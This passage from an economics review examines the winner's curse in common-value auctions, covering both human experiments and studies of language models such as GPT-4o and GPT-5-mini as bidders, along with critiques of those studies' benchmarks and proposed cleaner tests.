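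It is not clear why competition distorts estimates of prizes but not of probabilities. The researchers suggest that bidders with a signal in percent have to convert it into money, which makes them calculate the expected payoff, while bidders with a signal of 60 credits already have an amount of money and may forget that the ticket usually pays nothing. They also suggest that people who want to win think mostly about the largest prize they might get. No experiment has yet tested either suggestion directly.

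### How much each step explains

Errors in estimating the value account for most of the overbidding on Ngangoué and Schotter's tickets, but they probably matter less in standard laboratory auctions, where the signal is right on average and bidders do not have to multiply it by anything. Estimating value is harder for oil companies and contractors, so their estimates could be a larger source of error. The ticket results are still a reason not to assume that every high bid comes from neglecting what winning implies.

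Koch and Penczynski's games make it possible to divide the distance from equilibrium roughly among the other three steps. The total distance was 0.81, and 0.29 (36%) remained when people did not have to condition on winning or predict a human rival. This part must come mostly from choosing a bad bid when the consequences are already clear. The shares for conditioning and prediction depend on which is added first, because each difficulty makes the other worse. Conditioning on winning accounts for 0.18 (22%) if it is added first and 0.32 (40%) if it is added last. Predicting rivals accounts for 25% to 42%.

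These shares would differ in another task. When a computer deals the cards in the takeover problem, people have no rivals to predict, yet they still bid too much. Describing the bids as gambles cut the share of wrong choices by 63% to 78% with card values of 0 and 99, and by 41% to 51% with values of 20 and 119. This suggests that failures of contingent reasoning cause about half of the mistakes or more. Most of the rest come from people who choose a losing gamble even when it is described to them as a gamble.

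Predicting rivals' bids more accurately would not always help bidders. In one experiment, bidders for tickets with uncertain prizes predicted their strongest rival's bid about correctly but still bid too much. This fits what Ivanov and colleagues found when people bid against copies of their own earlier bids.

Contingent reasoning is the strongest candidate for a general cause of the winner's curse, because it is the only difficulty that auctions and the takeover problem share. But prompting people to think about winning corrects only part of the error. The Dutch clock closed about a quarter of the gap between silent-clock bids and equilibrium, and winners still lost money. Many bidders who notice that their signal is probably the highest still do not know how far below that signal the item's value is likely to be.

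## Language models as bidders, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can describe an auction to a language model and ask it for a bid, which costs far less than paying people to take part. In *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, Zhu, Horton and colleagues (2024) ran more than 1,000 auctions with OpenAI's GPT-4 for under $100. Some were common-value auctions, and the researchers concluded that the model behaved like human bidders in many ways.

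The same group, with new members, extended this work in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), first drafted in May 2024 and last revised in September 2026. They want to know whether language models can stand in for people in comparisons of auction designs. The winner's curse is a useful test because so much is known about how people bid in common-value auctions.

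### How a model takes part

Each bidder is a separate query to a language model, and all the bidders in an auction use the same model. The prompt gives the bidder a name, such as Andy, lists the other bidders and explains the rules. In the common-value auctions, bidders are told that the prize has the same true value for everyone and that this value is equally likely to be anywhere in a given range. Each bidder receives a "perceived value", which is the true value plus or minus a random error of up to a given size. The winner gains the true value.

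The prompt then states that the model can bid only once and should maximize expected profit. The model has to write a plan of up to 100 words before naming a bid.

In a July 2025 draft, Shah and colleagues drew true values between 20 and 79 and gave each bidder a perceived value with an error of up to 20. The perceived value is a signal, and the design is close to the standard model. If four bidders all bid their perceived values, the winner would lose 12 on average in a first-price auction and 4 in a second-price one.

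A model that knew auction theory could work out the equilibrium bid from the prompt, but the rules include no warning that the highest perceived value is probably too high. Kagel and Levin's human participants had more help, including practice auctions and the item's lowest and highest possible values.

In the main experiments, each auction is a single round, so bidders have no earlier results to learn from. They also have no cash balance to lose, so the disputes about limited liability and about bankrupt participants leaving the experiment don't arise.

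The September 2026 version covers five models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that do not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, which generates extended reasoning before it answers. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a much smaller model. Shah and colleagues did not train any of the five models to bid or to imitate people.

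The design changed a good deal between versions. In the July 2025 draft, the common-value auctions were all second-price, with two to six bidders. As bidders were added, the winner's median profit fell and was more often negative. The researchers reported that bids were, on the whole, neither above nor below the perceived values, and concluded that the models played at about the level of experienced people. The September 2026 version adds first-price common-value auctions, groups of seven and a comparison of several models. Its claims about how closely the models resemble people are more cautious.

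### What GPT-4o's winners earned

The most detailed common-value results are for GPT-4o. The table gives the winner's profit in the September 2026 version.

| Format and number of bidders | Mean profit | Median profit | Winners who made a profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-price, 4 | −2.54 | −3.00 | 24% |
| First-price, 5 | −4.40 | −4.00 | 6% |
| First-price, 6 | −5.46 | −5.05 | 4% |
| First-price, 7 | −5.55 | −5.30 | 0% |
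| Second-price, 4 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 58% |
| Second-price, 5 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 46% |
| Second-price, 6 | −2.82 | −1.75 | 18% |
| Second-price, 7 | −2.83 | −2.00 | 12% |

GPT-4o suffered from the winner's curse in first-price auctions. Its winners lost money on average in groups of every size, and the medians show that a few extreme bids did not cause the losses. In second-price auctions, the average loss was statistically significant only with six or seven bidders.

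The reported significance tests are consistent with a sample of 50 auctions per row, which gives the means standard errors of about 0.4 to 0.7. These errors are small enough to establish the losses in first-price auctions, but too large to rank neighbouring group sizes reliably. Going from six bidders to seven made almost no difference in either format.

Winners who broke even or made a small profit may still have bid too much. In the equilibrium of a second-price auction with four bidders, the winner earns 0.3 times the largest possible error. If errors went up to 20, as in the July 2025 draft, the winner would earn 6.0, but GPT-4o's winners earned only 1.30.

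The size of the errors also affects how to interpret the decline in profits, because equilibrium profits fall too as rivals are added. If the errors were up to 20, the equilibrium profit in a first-price auction would fall from 8.0 with four bidders to 5.0 with seven. GPT-4o's average result fell by the same 3.0, so it would have overbid by about as much in large groups as in small ones. If the errors were smaller, the equilibrium profit would fall by less, and GPT-4o's overbidding would be worse in large groups.

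In second-price auctions, GPT-4o's average result fell by 4.1 when the number of bidders rose from four to seven. The equilibrium profit would fall by only 1.7 with errors of up to 20, so GPT-4o's overbidding probably got worse as rivals were added. People's overbidding also got worse with more rivals in these auctions.

Shah and colleagues compare GPT-4o's losses in first-price auctions with human losses of about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven, which they attribute to Kagel and Levin's 1986 study. But the experienced bidders in that study made a profit in small groups and lost only 54 cents on average in large ones. The quoted losses look more like those of the beginners in Levin and colleagues' 1996 study. If so, GPT-4o resembles a human beginner in first-price auctions rather than the experienced bidder described in the July 2025 draft.

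The same bids always produce a smaller loss, or a larger profit, in a second-price auction than in a first-price auction. GPT-4o's smaller losses in second-price auctions could therefore occur even if it ignored the payment rule, so they do not show that these auctions were easier for it.

### A score for comparing models

To compare models across auctions, Shah and colleagues calculate how far bids are, on average, from the equilibrium bid, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. For example, when three people bid in a first-price auction and their private values are spread evenly from 0 to 99, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value and averages 33. Bids that miss it by an average of 3.3, in either direction, score 10%.

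Few human experiments report results in this form, so for private-value auctions, Shah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the published averages and frequencies, simulated bids from it, and scored those bids. For common-value auctions, they based the human score on published profits. The table gives the scores for people and the two OpenAI models.

| | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
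| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Below 1.4% | Below 1.4% | 30.2% | 14.8% |

GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at equilibrium when values were private. All 87 of its first-price bids were within 2% of the benchmark, so it could evidently calculate how much to shade its bids. Yet it scored 30.2% and 14.8% when the value was common. Its skill in private-value auctions did not carry over fully to common-value auctions, where bidders also have to consider what winning implies about the value.

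The other three models also deviated more from the benchmark in first-price common-value auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. This is the only ordering in the study that holds for all five models. With private values, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. Llama-3-8B scored above 38% in every private-value format, and its scores ranked the formats in nearly the reverse of the human order.

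The models' errors often differed from people's in direction. In a second-price auction with private values, the equilibrium is for bidders to bid their own value. Among bids more than 2% away from that value, 92% of people's were too high, compared with 19% of GPT-4o's and none of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model whose errors were mostly too high, at 67%. Shah and colleagues conclude that models can help predict which of two designs people will find harder, but not the size or direction of people's errors.

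### How far the common-value scores can be trusted

The common-value scores are harder to interpret than the private-value scores because Shah and colleagues calculate them differently. In one appendix, they divide the average error by the range of equilibrium bids instead of by the average equilibrium bid. In another, they describe the common-value score as based on profits. GPT-5-mini's common-value score of 30.2% is therefore not on the same scale as its private-value score of 1.4%, so the two scores don't show that its errors were over 20 times as large in common-value auctions.

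A score based on profits would be above zero even for perfect bidding, unless it compared profits for the same draws. A winner who bids correctly may still earn more or less than the average equilibrium profit, depending on how far their signal was from the value.

The second-price benchmark is also doubtful. For first-price auctions, the appendix uses the standard equilibrium bid, x − e + Y. For second-price auctions, it appears to use the bidder's signal, x, which is the equilibrium bid only with two bidders. With more bidders, x is the naive bid, so a model that bid well could score badly. The July 2025 draft used a different benchmark, the item's expected value given that the bidder's signal is the highest. This is too low for a second-price auction. With two bidders and errors of up to 20, it is 6.7 below the equilibrium bid.

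GPT-5-mini's first-price score is therefore better evidence that it has trouble with common values than its second-price score is. GPT-4o's losses don't depend on any of these choices.

The scores also come from small samples. GPT-4o's scores come from 96 first-price and 92 second-price common-value auctions. In the sealed-bid private-value formats, each of the other models made about 90 bids, a third as many as GPT-4o. Repeated answers from one model are less informative than answers from different people. Fifty auctions with seven copies of GPT-4o show fairly precisely how GPT-4o responds to one prompt, but they are not equivalent to a sample of 350 people.

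Changing the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary at random, shows how unstable the scores are. The table gives GPT-4o's common-value scores at three temperatures, with the number of auctions in brackets.

| Temperature | First-price | Second-price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 39.0% (30) | 35.5% (100) |
| 0.5 | 60.0% (96) | 40.6% (92) |
| 1.0 | 42.9% (30) | 33.5% (99) |

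The first-price score was highest at the middle temperature, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. It was above the second-price score at every temperature, but at the lowest temperature it did so in only 76% of the random resamples that Shah and colleagues drew from their data. Differences of 10 or even 20 percentage points between models are weak evidence that the models really differ.

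The wording of the prompt might also matter. The July 2025 draft reports that in private-value auctions, changing the prompt's language, currency or style made no qualitative difference, but explaining the auction's logic could change bids dramatically. In the later version, describing a sealed-bid auction as if the price were rising on a clock brought GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Haiku's bids closer to their values. It did not help Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose bids were already close. Shah and colleagues report no similar test for common-value auctions, so it isn't known whether a sentence explaining what winning implies would have reduced GPT-4o's losses.

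### High signals, low signals and aggressive rivals

The other direct test is *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It put ChatGPT and DeepSeek into common-value auctions against programmed bidders, some of which followed the equilibrium strategy while others simulated human bidding. The study is about competition between people and AI, but it used programs in place of human bidders.

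Both models deviated systematically from equilibrium. They shaded their bids somewhat when their signals were high, but still bid aggressively enough to suffer the winner's curse. When their signals were low, they made little allowance for the chance that they had underestimated the item's value. The study's abstract gives no amounts, so one can't tell whether the losses were as large as GPT-4o's.

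High and low signals need different corrections if they are near the ends of the range of possible values. In the July 2025 draft, values range from 20 to 79 and signals can be off by up to 20. If a bidder's signal is 95, the item must be worth between 75 and 79, so the signal is at least 16 too high. If the signal is 5, the item must be worth between 20 and 25, so the signal is at least 15 too low. A bidder should make these corrections before considering rivals. If the high signals in the ICLR study were also near the top of the range, some of the models' losses could come from overlooking the range of values.

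*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* found that the equilibrium bid may not be a bidder's best reply to a language model, especially an aggressive one. The equilibrium bid was a less reliable guide to the best reply in larger auctions and when the value was more uncertain.

The standard model predicts part of this. In a second-price auction, the best bid against rivals who bid their own signals is below the equilibrium bid by

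e(N−2)/[N(N−1)],

which grows in proportion to e, in line with what the study found about uncertainty. But the gap shrinks as bidders are added. With e = 12, it falls from 2.0 with four bidders to 1.4 with seven. The effect of larger auctions must therefore have another cause, such as models that changed their bids when they had more rivals. In first-price auctions, where the equilibrium bid stays close to the best reply, an equilibrium bidder should have little to gain by adjusting.

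The study suggests that auction organizers may need to consider more than equilibrium predictions when language models take part. The second-price calculation implies that a person facing models that bid aggressively should bid less and accept winning less often, rather than match their bids.

### Learning from earlier rounds

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* found that the winner's curse became less severe when the models could see the outcomes of earlier auctions. This seems to conflict with what Shah and colleagues found when GPT-4o bid in 15 rounds of private-value auctions.

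In those auctions, the prompt listed the bidder's value, bid and profit from each past round, along with the price paid and everyone's bids. It also included an instruction to learn from this history. GPT-4o's average deviation in first-price auctions was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. In second-price auctions it rose from 12.8% to 14.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

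The two results may both be right, because mistakes are easier to notice in common-value auctions. GPT-4o usually bids too much in first-price auctions with private values, but a bid above equilibrium can still be below the bidder's value, in which case the winner makes a smaller profit than it could have. In the July 2025 draft, 82% of first-price bids were below the bidder's value. In second-price auctions GPT-4o usually bids too little, and the only harm is an occasional missed purchase. In a common-value auction, a winner who bids too much often sees a loss, and people also seem to learn mainly from losses.

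The studies used different models and different auctions, so either could explain the difference in learning. Giving GPT-4o the same history in a common-value auction would separate the two explanations. Improvement with feedback also does not show that the models had inferred why they were losing money. A model that lowered its bids after each loss would also improve, but might start losing money again if the number of rivals changed.

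### Newer models

Most other research on language models in auctions is about different questions, such as whether models collude or how they use information. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but only with private values. Three bidders, each with a value from 0 to 49, compete in a single auction. The experiment varies how the prompt explains the rules but not the rules themselves. One explanation describes the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids.

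Nobody appears to have published a common-value test of the strongest models available in December 2026, or of any model released that year. In the tests so far, several older models suffered from the winner's curse, and GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly with private values but departed from the benchmark with common ones. Newer reasoning models may do better, since the prompt contains everything needed to calculate the right bid, but even excellent bidding in private-value auctions would not show that they bid well in common-value ones.

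## Whether the models' losses come from ignoring what winning implies

GPT-4o lost money in first-price common-value auctions, much as inexperienced people do. In the standard human experiments, a bidder's signal was a good estimate of the value, apart from what winning implied. The auctions for language models may have been different, because the stated range of values was probably more informative than the signals. In that case, GPT-4o could have avoided most of its losses by basing its bids on the range, even if they didn't account for what winning implied.

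### A narrow range and very noisy signals

*Learning from Synthetic Labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of the main study, used true values from 20 to 79. The September 2026 version describes a baseline with true values from 20 to 29, while each signal can still be wrong by up to 20 in either direction.

With these settings, a signal between 9 and 40 gives a bidder no information about the value, because every value from 20 to 29 is equally likely to have produced it. Whatever the true value, signals are spread evenly over 40 units, and 31 of those units lie between 9 and 40, so 77.5% of signals are uninformative. A bidder who receives one should estimate the value at 24.5, whether the signal is 12 or 38.

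Winning gives a bidder a little more information about the item's value. Suppose that there are four bidders, that higher signals lead to higher bids, and that the winner's signal is 36.5, the average for the highest of four. All three rivals would have lower signals 76% of the time if the item were worth 20, but only 32% if it were worth 29. Winning therefore makes low values more likely than high ones, but the possible values are so close together that the expected value falls only from 24.5 to 23.9. With seven bidders and a typical highest signal of 39.5, it falls by 1.1. If the range of values had been wide, signal errors of this size would have required corrections of 12 with four bidders and 15 with seven.

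The appendix that reports GPT-4o's profits doesn't repeat the range of values, but the profits fit the narrow range better. In first-price auctions, their standard deviation was 3.87 with four bidders and 2.93 with seven. If values had run from 20 to 79 and the highest signal had won, the standard deviations should have been at least 5.8 and 4.1, because such noisy signals leave the value very uncertain. A wide range with smaller signal errors could also explain the low figures, but neither version of the study describes such auctions.

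If the range was 20 to 29, the item was worth 24.5 on average, and GPT-4o's average winning bid was 24.5 plus its average loss. The table compares GPT-4o's losses in first-price auctions with those of bidders who use the range correctly and bid their estimate of the value without considering what winning implies.

| Bidders | GPT-4o's average winning bid | GPT-4o's average loss | Average loss from ignoring only what winning implies |
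| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 27.0 | 2.54 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 28.9 | 4.40 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 30.0 | 5.46 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 30.1 | 5.55 | 0.9 |

With six or seven bidders, the average winning bid was about 30, although the item could not be worth more than 29. A bidder doesn't need to understand adverse selection to see that such a bid must lose money. Ignoring what winning implies would account for only about a fifth of the loss with four bidders and a sixth with seven. Most of the loss would come from trusting the signal more than the stated range of values.

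This does not show that GPT-4o accounted for what winning implies. A bidder who overlooked the range but subtracted the usual correction of 12 from a signal of 36.5 would bid 24.5 and roughly break even. GPT-4o evidently made neither correction in full. But a bidder who uses the range needs very little further correction, so these auctions are a poor test of whether a model conditions on winning.

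The wider range in the earlier draft allows a better test. Knowing the range tells a bidder with a signal between 40 and 59 nothing more about the item's value, and with four bidders, that bidder should expect the highest signal to exceed the value by 12. On the whole, models in that draft bid neither above nor below their signals, which is what one would expect if they ignored what winning implies. However, only about a third of signals fall between 40 and 59, and bidders with other signals also had to account for the ends of the range.

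### Benchmarks and payment rules

The benchmarks in the September 2026 version don't suit the narrow range. The first-price formula, x − e + Y, holds only away from the ends of the range. With e = 20, no signal qualifies, because it would have to be both above 40 and below 9. With four bidders, the formula gives a bid of about 42 for a signal of 24.5, and its lowest bid for any signal is 27.8, well above the item's average value. The second-price benchmark is apparently the bidder's own signal, but the equilibrium bid for a signal of 36.5 is about 24.

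In second-price auctions, someone who always bid 24.5 would be close to equilibrium but would miss the printed benchmark by about 10 on average. If the score measures bids the way one appendix describes, this bidder would score at least 21%, while GPT-5-mini scored 14.8%. Unless Shah and colleagues used other settings or formulas to calculate the scores, neither common-value score shows that GPT-5-mini had trouble accounting for what winning implies.

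GPT-4o may have bid a roughly fixed share of its signal. With the narrow range, its average winning bid in first-price auctions was between 74% and 77% of the average highest signal, whatever the number of bidders. In second-price auctions, the average price was between 78% and 83% of the average second-highest signal. The models' plans sometimes include such rules. For example, one plan in a private-value auction was to bid 65% of the bidder's value, with occasional random bids to be less predictable.

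Identical bids lose less under second-price rules. If every bidder offers 76% of its signal, for example, the average results are as follows.

| Bidders | First-price result | Second-price result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −3.2 | 2.8 |
| 7 | −5.5 | −1.7 |

All five models, like people, scored worse under first-price rules. If the scores reflect profits, as another appendix indicates, identical bids in both formats could explain this result. It is therefore weak evidence that models and people find the same auctions difficult.

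The narrow range also lowers the equilibrium profit. The winner of a second-price auction with four bidders would earn only about 0.5, compared with 6.0 if the range were wide. GPT-4o's winners earned 1.30, more than this benchmark, so their profit would not show that they had bid too much.

### From beliefs to bids

A model might infer something useful about a game but fail to use it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for this gap in three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained linear probes, a kind of simple statistical model, to predict hidden facts about a game from a language model's internal activity just before it acted. They called these predictions the model's internal beliefs and compared them with the model's answers to direct questions.

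The models' internal beliefs were more accurate than their stated beliefs in four of five tasks, which included inferring an opponent's strategy and private card. But the models often acted on neither set of beliefs. In repeated games with two players and two actions, they would have earned higher payoffs in about 95% of games by choosing the best action given their internal beliefs. Llama's own choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play.

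A probe can detect information that plays no part in a model's decision. To check whether the models used the beliefs the probe detected, the researchers shifted the models' internal activity in the direction the probe associated with a different belief. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices the expected way in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Internal beliefs had some influence on actions, but not much. Writing these beliefs into the prompt changed choices more, but did not consistently raise payoffs.

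The models also had trouble combining inferences. The larger ones identified an opponent's type with over 75% accuracy when they only had to match past actions to one of two strategies, but accuracy fell below 65% when each type had a different strategy for each of two kinds of round. A bidder who conditions on winning faces a similar problem, because they have to use the fact of winning to infer rivals' signals, and then use those signals to infer the item's value. But none of the games was an auction. The prompt in the repeated games also asked for a single letter with no explanation, so models that can reason in writing may do better.

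Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, studied the final step, choosing a bid, by providing everything else. They gave six small reasoning models a private value and a menu of five or seven bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. The best choice was the bid with the largest value of

chance of winning × (value − bid).

In tests based on eBay prices, the researchers made the models reason for exactly 768 tokens (words or parts of words). The models' wrong choices lost them 7% to 17% of the profit that a calculator's bids would have earned. Five of the six models rarely made arithmetic errors. Most of the loss came from wrong choices that a model made after writing down the value of the best bid, and the wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu.

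Some of these mistakes came from how the researchers ended the reasoning. One model calculated the best bid and ranked it above the others, but ran out of tokens while evaluating the last option and then chose the highest bid. When it could finish, it chose correctly. With up to 4,096 tokens, five of the models recovered 91% to 100% of the calculator's advantage over a version that did no reasoning. But the tendency towards high bids remained when the researchers properly marked the end of the reasoning before asking for an answer.

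A model with this tendency could overpay in a common-value auction even if it estimated the item's value correctly. The length of the reasoning may also matter. Shah and colleagues limited each bidder's written plan to 100 words, while the models that Khaleti and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from reasoning shorter than 256 tokens. However, the models in the Khaleti study were much smaller than GPT-4o, and their developers had trained them to reason at length.

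Larger models that don't reason at length seem to make their mistakes earlier, when they plan their bids. *Engineering Simplicity* compared the plans and bids of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B in second-price private-value auctions. When a plan included an amount, the bid almost always matched it. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one.

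### Bargaining with a better-informed opponent

In the takeover problem, a buyer bargains with a seller who knows more about the item. Other bargaining experiments also give one side more information, but that information is often irrelevant to the item's value to the other side.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had copies of the same model bargain over goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum price. In some negotiations one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range of the opponent's. Each figure in the table is the less-informed side's average share of the possible gains across 80 negotiations.

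| Model | Reasons before answering | Less-informed buyer | Less-informed seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 58% | 64% |

The side with less information did better in every case, although bargaining theory generally predicts the opposite. It opened with an offer beyond the opponent's true limit about two-thirds of the time. The better-informed side made softer opening offers and conceded more. Less-informed buyers gained less when the models reasoned before answering, but less-informed sellers showed no such pattern. The reasoning and non-reasoning models came from different companies, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

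These results don't show that the models can avoid adverse selection. A bag of rice is worth the same to the buyer whatever the seller's minimum price is, and the researchers chose the price limits so that a deal could always benefit both sides. Unlike in the takeover problem, the seller's acceptance reveals only that the price meets the seller's minimum.

Models sometimes accept deals that lose them money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer who knew the demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who did not. The weakest of three groups of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, report that even frontier models accept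 prices beyond their own limits and fail to walk away when no price suits both sides. They attribute this partly to training that rewards agreeableness.

Neither study provides good evidence of a winner's curse. Liang and Xu gave the models the formulas for their payoffs, and the models that Bergemann and colleagues tested had access to their own limits. The losses therefore look like failures to check a deal rather than failures to infer something from the other side's willingness to make it. A model that fails to check deals could also overpay in a common-value auction, so researchers should check that it can reject an obviously bad deal before testing it for the winner's curse.

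### Prompts and simpler interfaces

*Engineering Simplicity* also tested ways to improve bidding. The table shows how changes to the prompt affected the average distance between bids and values in second-price auctions with private values from 0 to 49.

| Change to the prompt | Average error before | Average error after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lay out what happens if the bid wins or loses | 3.20 | 1.29 |
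| Explain that the bid decides whether one wins, not what one pays | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| Ask about the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Ask the model to consider its opponents | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| Tell the model to be risk-averse | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The first two changes helped, though the evidence for them is weaker after accounting for the fact that the researchers tested 20 changes. The worst-case prompt had no clear effect, and the last two made bids worse. An ascending-clock auction, in which bidders decide only whether to stay in at the current price, helped more than any of the prompts. On average, the models bid 2.67 below their values in sealed-bid auctions but quit only about 0.5 below them in clock auctions.

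Shah and colleagues had found a similar improvement with a clock when bidders' private values were correlated. Letting bidders see their rivals quit made no significant difference. They also found that bidders in second-price auctions bid better when told how to check whether a different bid would earn more, and worse when falsely advised to bid half their value.

All these improvements were in private-value auctions, where the models mostly bid too little and the remedies raised their bids. In a common-value auction, a prompt that persuades a model to bid its signal would increase its losses. A prompt to think about opponents might help, because the bidder has to consider how rivals' bids relate to their signals, which is unnecessary in a second-price auction with private values. Seeing rivals quit could also matter more, since it would reveal something about the item's value.

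The models' plans are a poor guide to whether a prompt has improved their bids. When the prompt explained that the bid doesn't set the price, bids improved, though none of the 600 resulting plans repeated the point. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43% but hardly changed the bids. So whether a plan mentions the winner's curse may not show whether the bid allows for it.

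### A test that would separate the causes

A better test would use a wide range of values and small errors. Suppose the item is worth between 100 and 900, four bidders take part, and signals can be wrong by up to 12. A bidder with a signal of 500 would then have no reason to adjust it for the limits of the range. Researchers could remove the need to predict rivals by using programmed bidders and telling the model that each bids 12 below its own signal.

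*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* used programmed rivals to represent people, but researchers would also need to measure the model's estimate of the item's value. They could ask some copies of the model for an estimate based on the signal alone, and ask others for one after telling them that their signal is the highest. Other copies would only bid, some of them after being told the same thing. Using separate copies would prevent one question from giving a hint about the next.

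The table shows what different mistakes would produce with a signal of 500. The best bid is the same with or without the news, because the model should already have bid as if its signal were the highest.

| How the model reasons | Estimate from the signal | Estimate after the news | Bid without the news | Bid after the news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly | 500 | 492.8 | 488 | 488 |
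| Overlooks what winning implies unless told that its signal is highest | 500 | 492.8 | Too high | 488 |
| Underestimates what having the highest signal implies | 500 | Above 492.8 | Too high | Too high |
| Estimates correctly but chooses too high a bid | 500 | 492.8 | Too high | Too high |

Testing the model on signals near the ends of the range would show whether it trusts them too much. For example, a signal of 95 means the item is worth between 100 and 107, so the model should estimate 103.5 before it accounts for what winning implies.

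Models may also know the right answer from economics texts without being able to work it out. In the ascending private-value auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy but never completed the bidding. A model could have learned that bidders should lower their bids in common-value auctions. To test this, researchers could compare an auction where that advice is right with one where it is wrong. With five bidders, one prize, signal errors of up to 12 and a second-price rule, the equilibrium bid is 7.2 below the signal. If there are instead four identical prizes and each winner pays the lowest of the five bids, the equilibrium bid is 7.2 above the signal. A model that has only memorised the advice would bid below its signal in both auctions.

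The takeover problem also needs to be disguised, because researchers have often published the usual version and its answer of zero. The item could instead be a violin worth between 20 and 120 to its owner and 50% more to the buyer. If the owner has had it appraised and will accept any offer at or above its value, the best offer is 40. A model that repeats the usual answer would offer zero, while one that ignores what the owner knows might offer between 70 and 105. In a second version, the owner doesn't know the violin's value and will accept any offer of at least 70, the average, so the best offer is 70. A model that makes the same offer in both versions has ignored what the owner knows.
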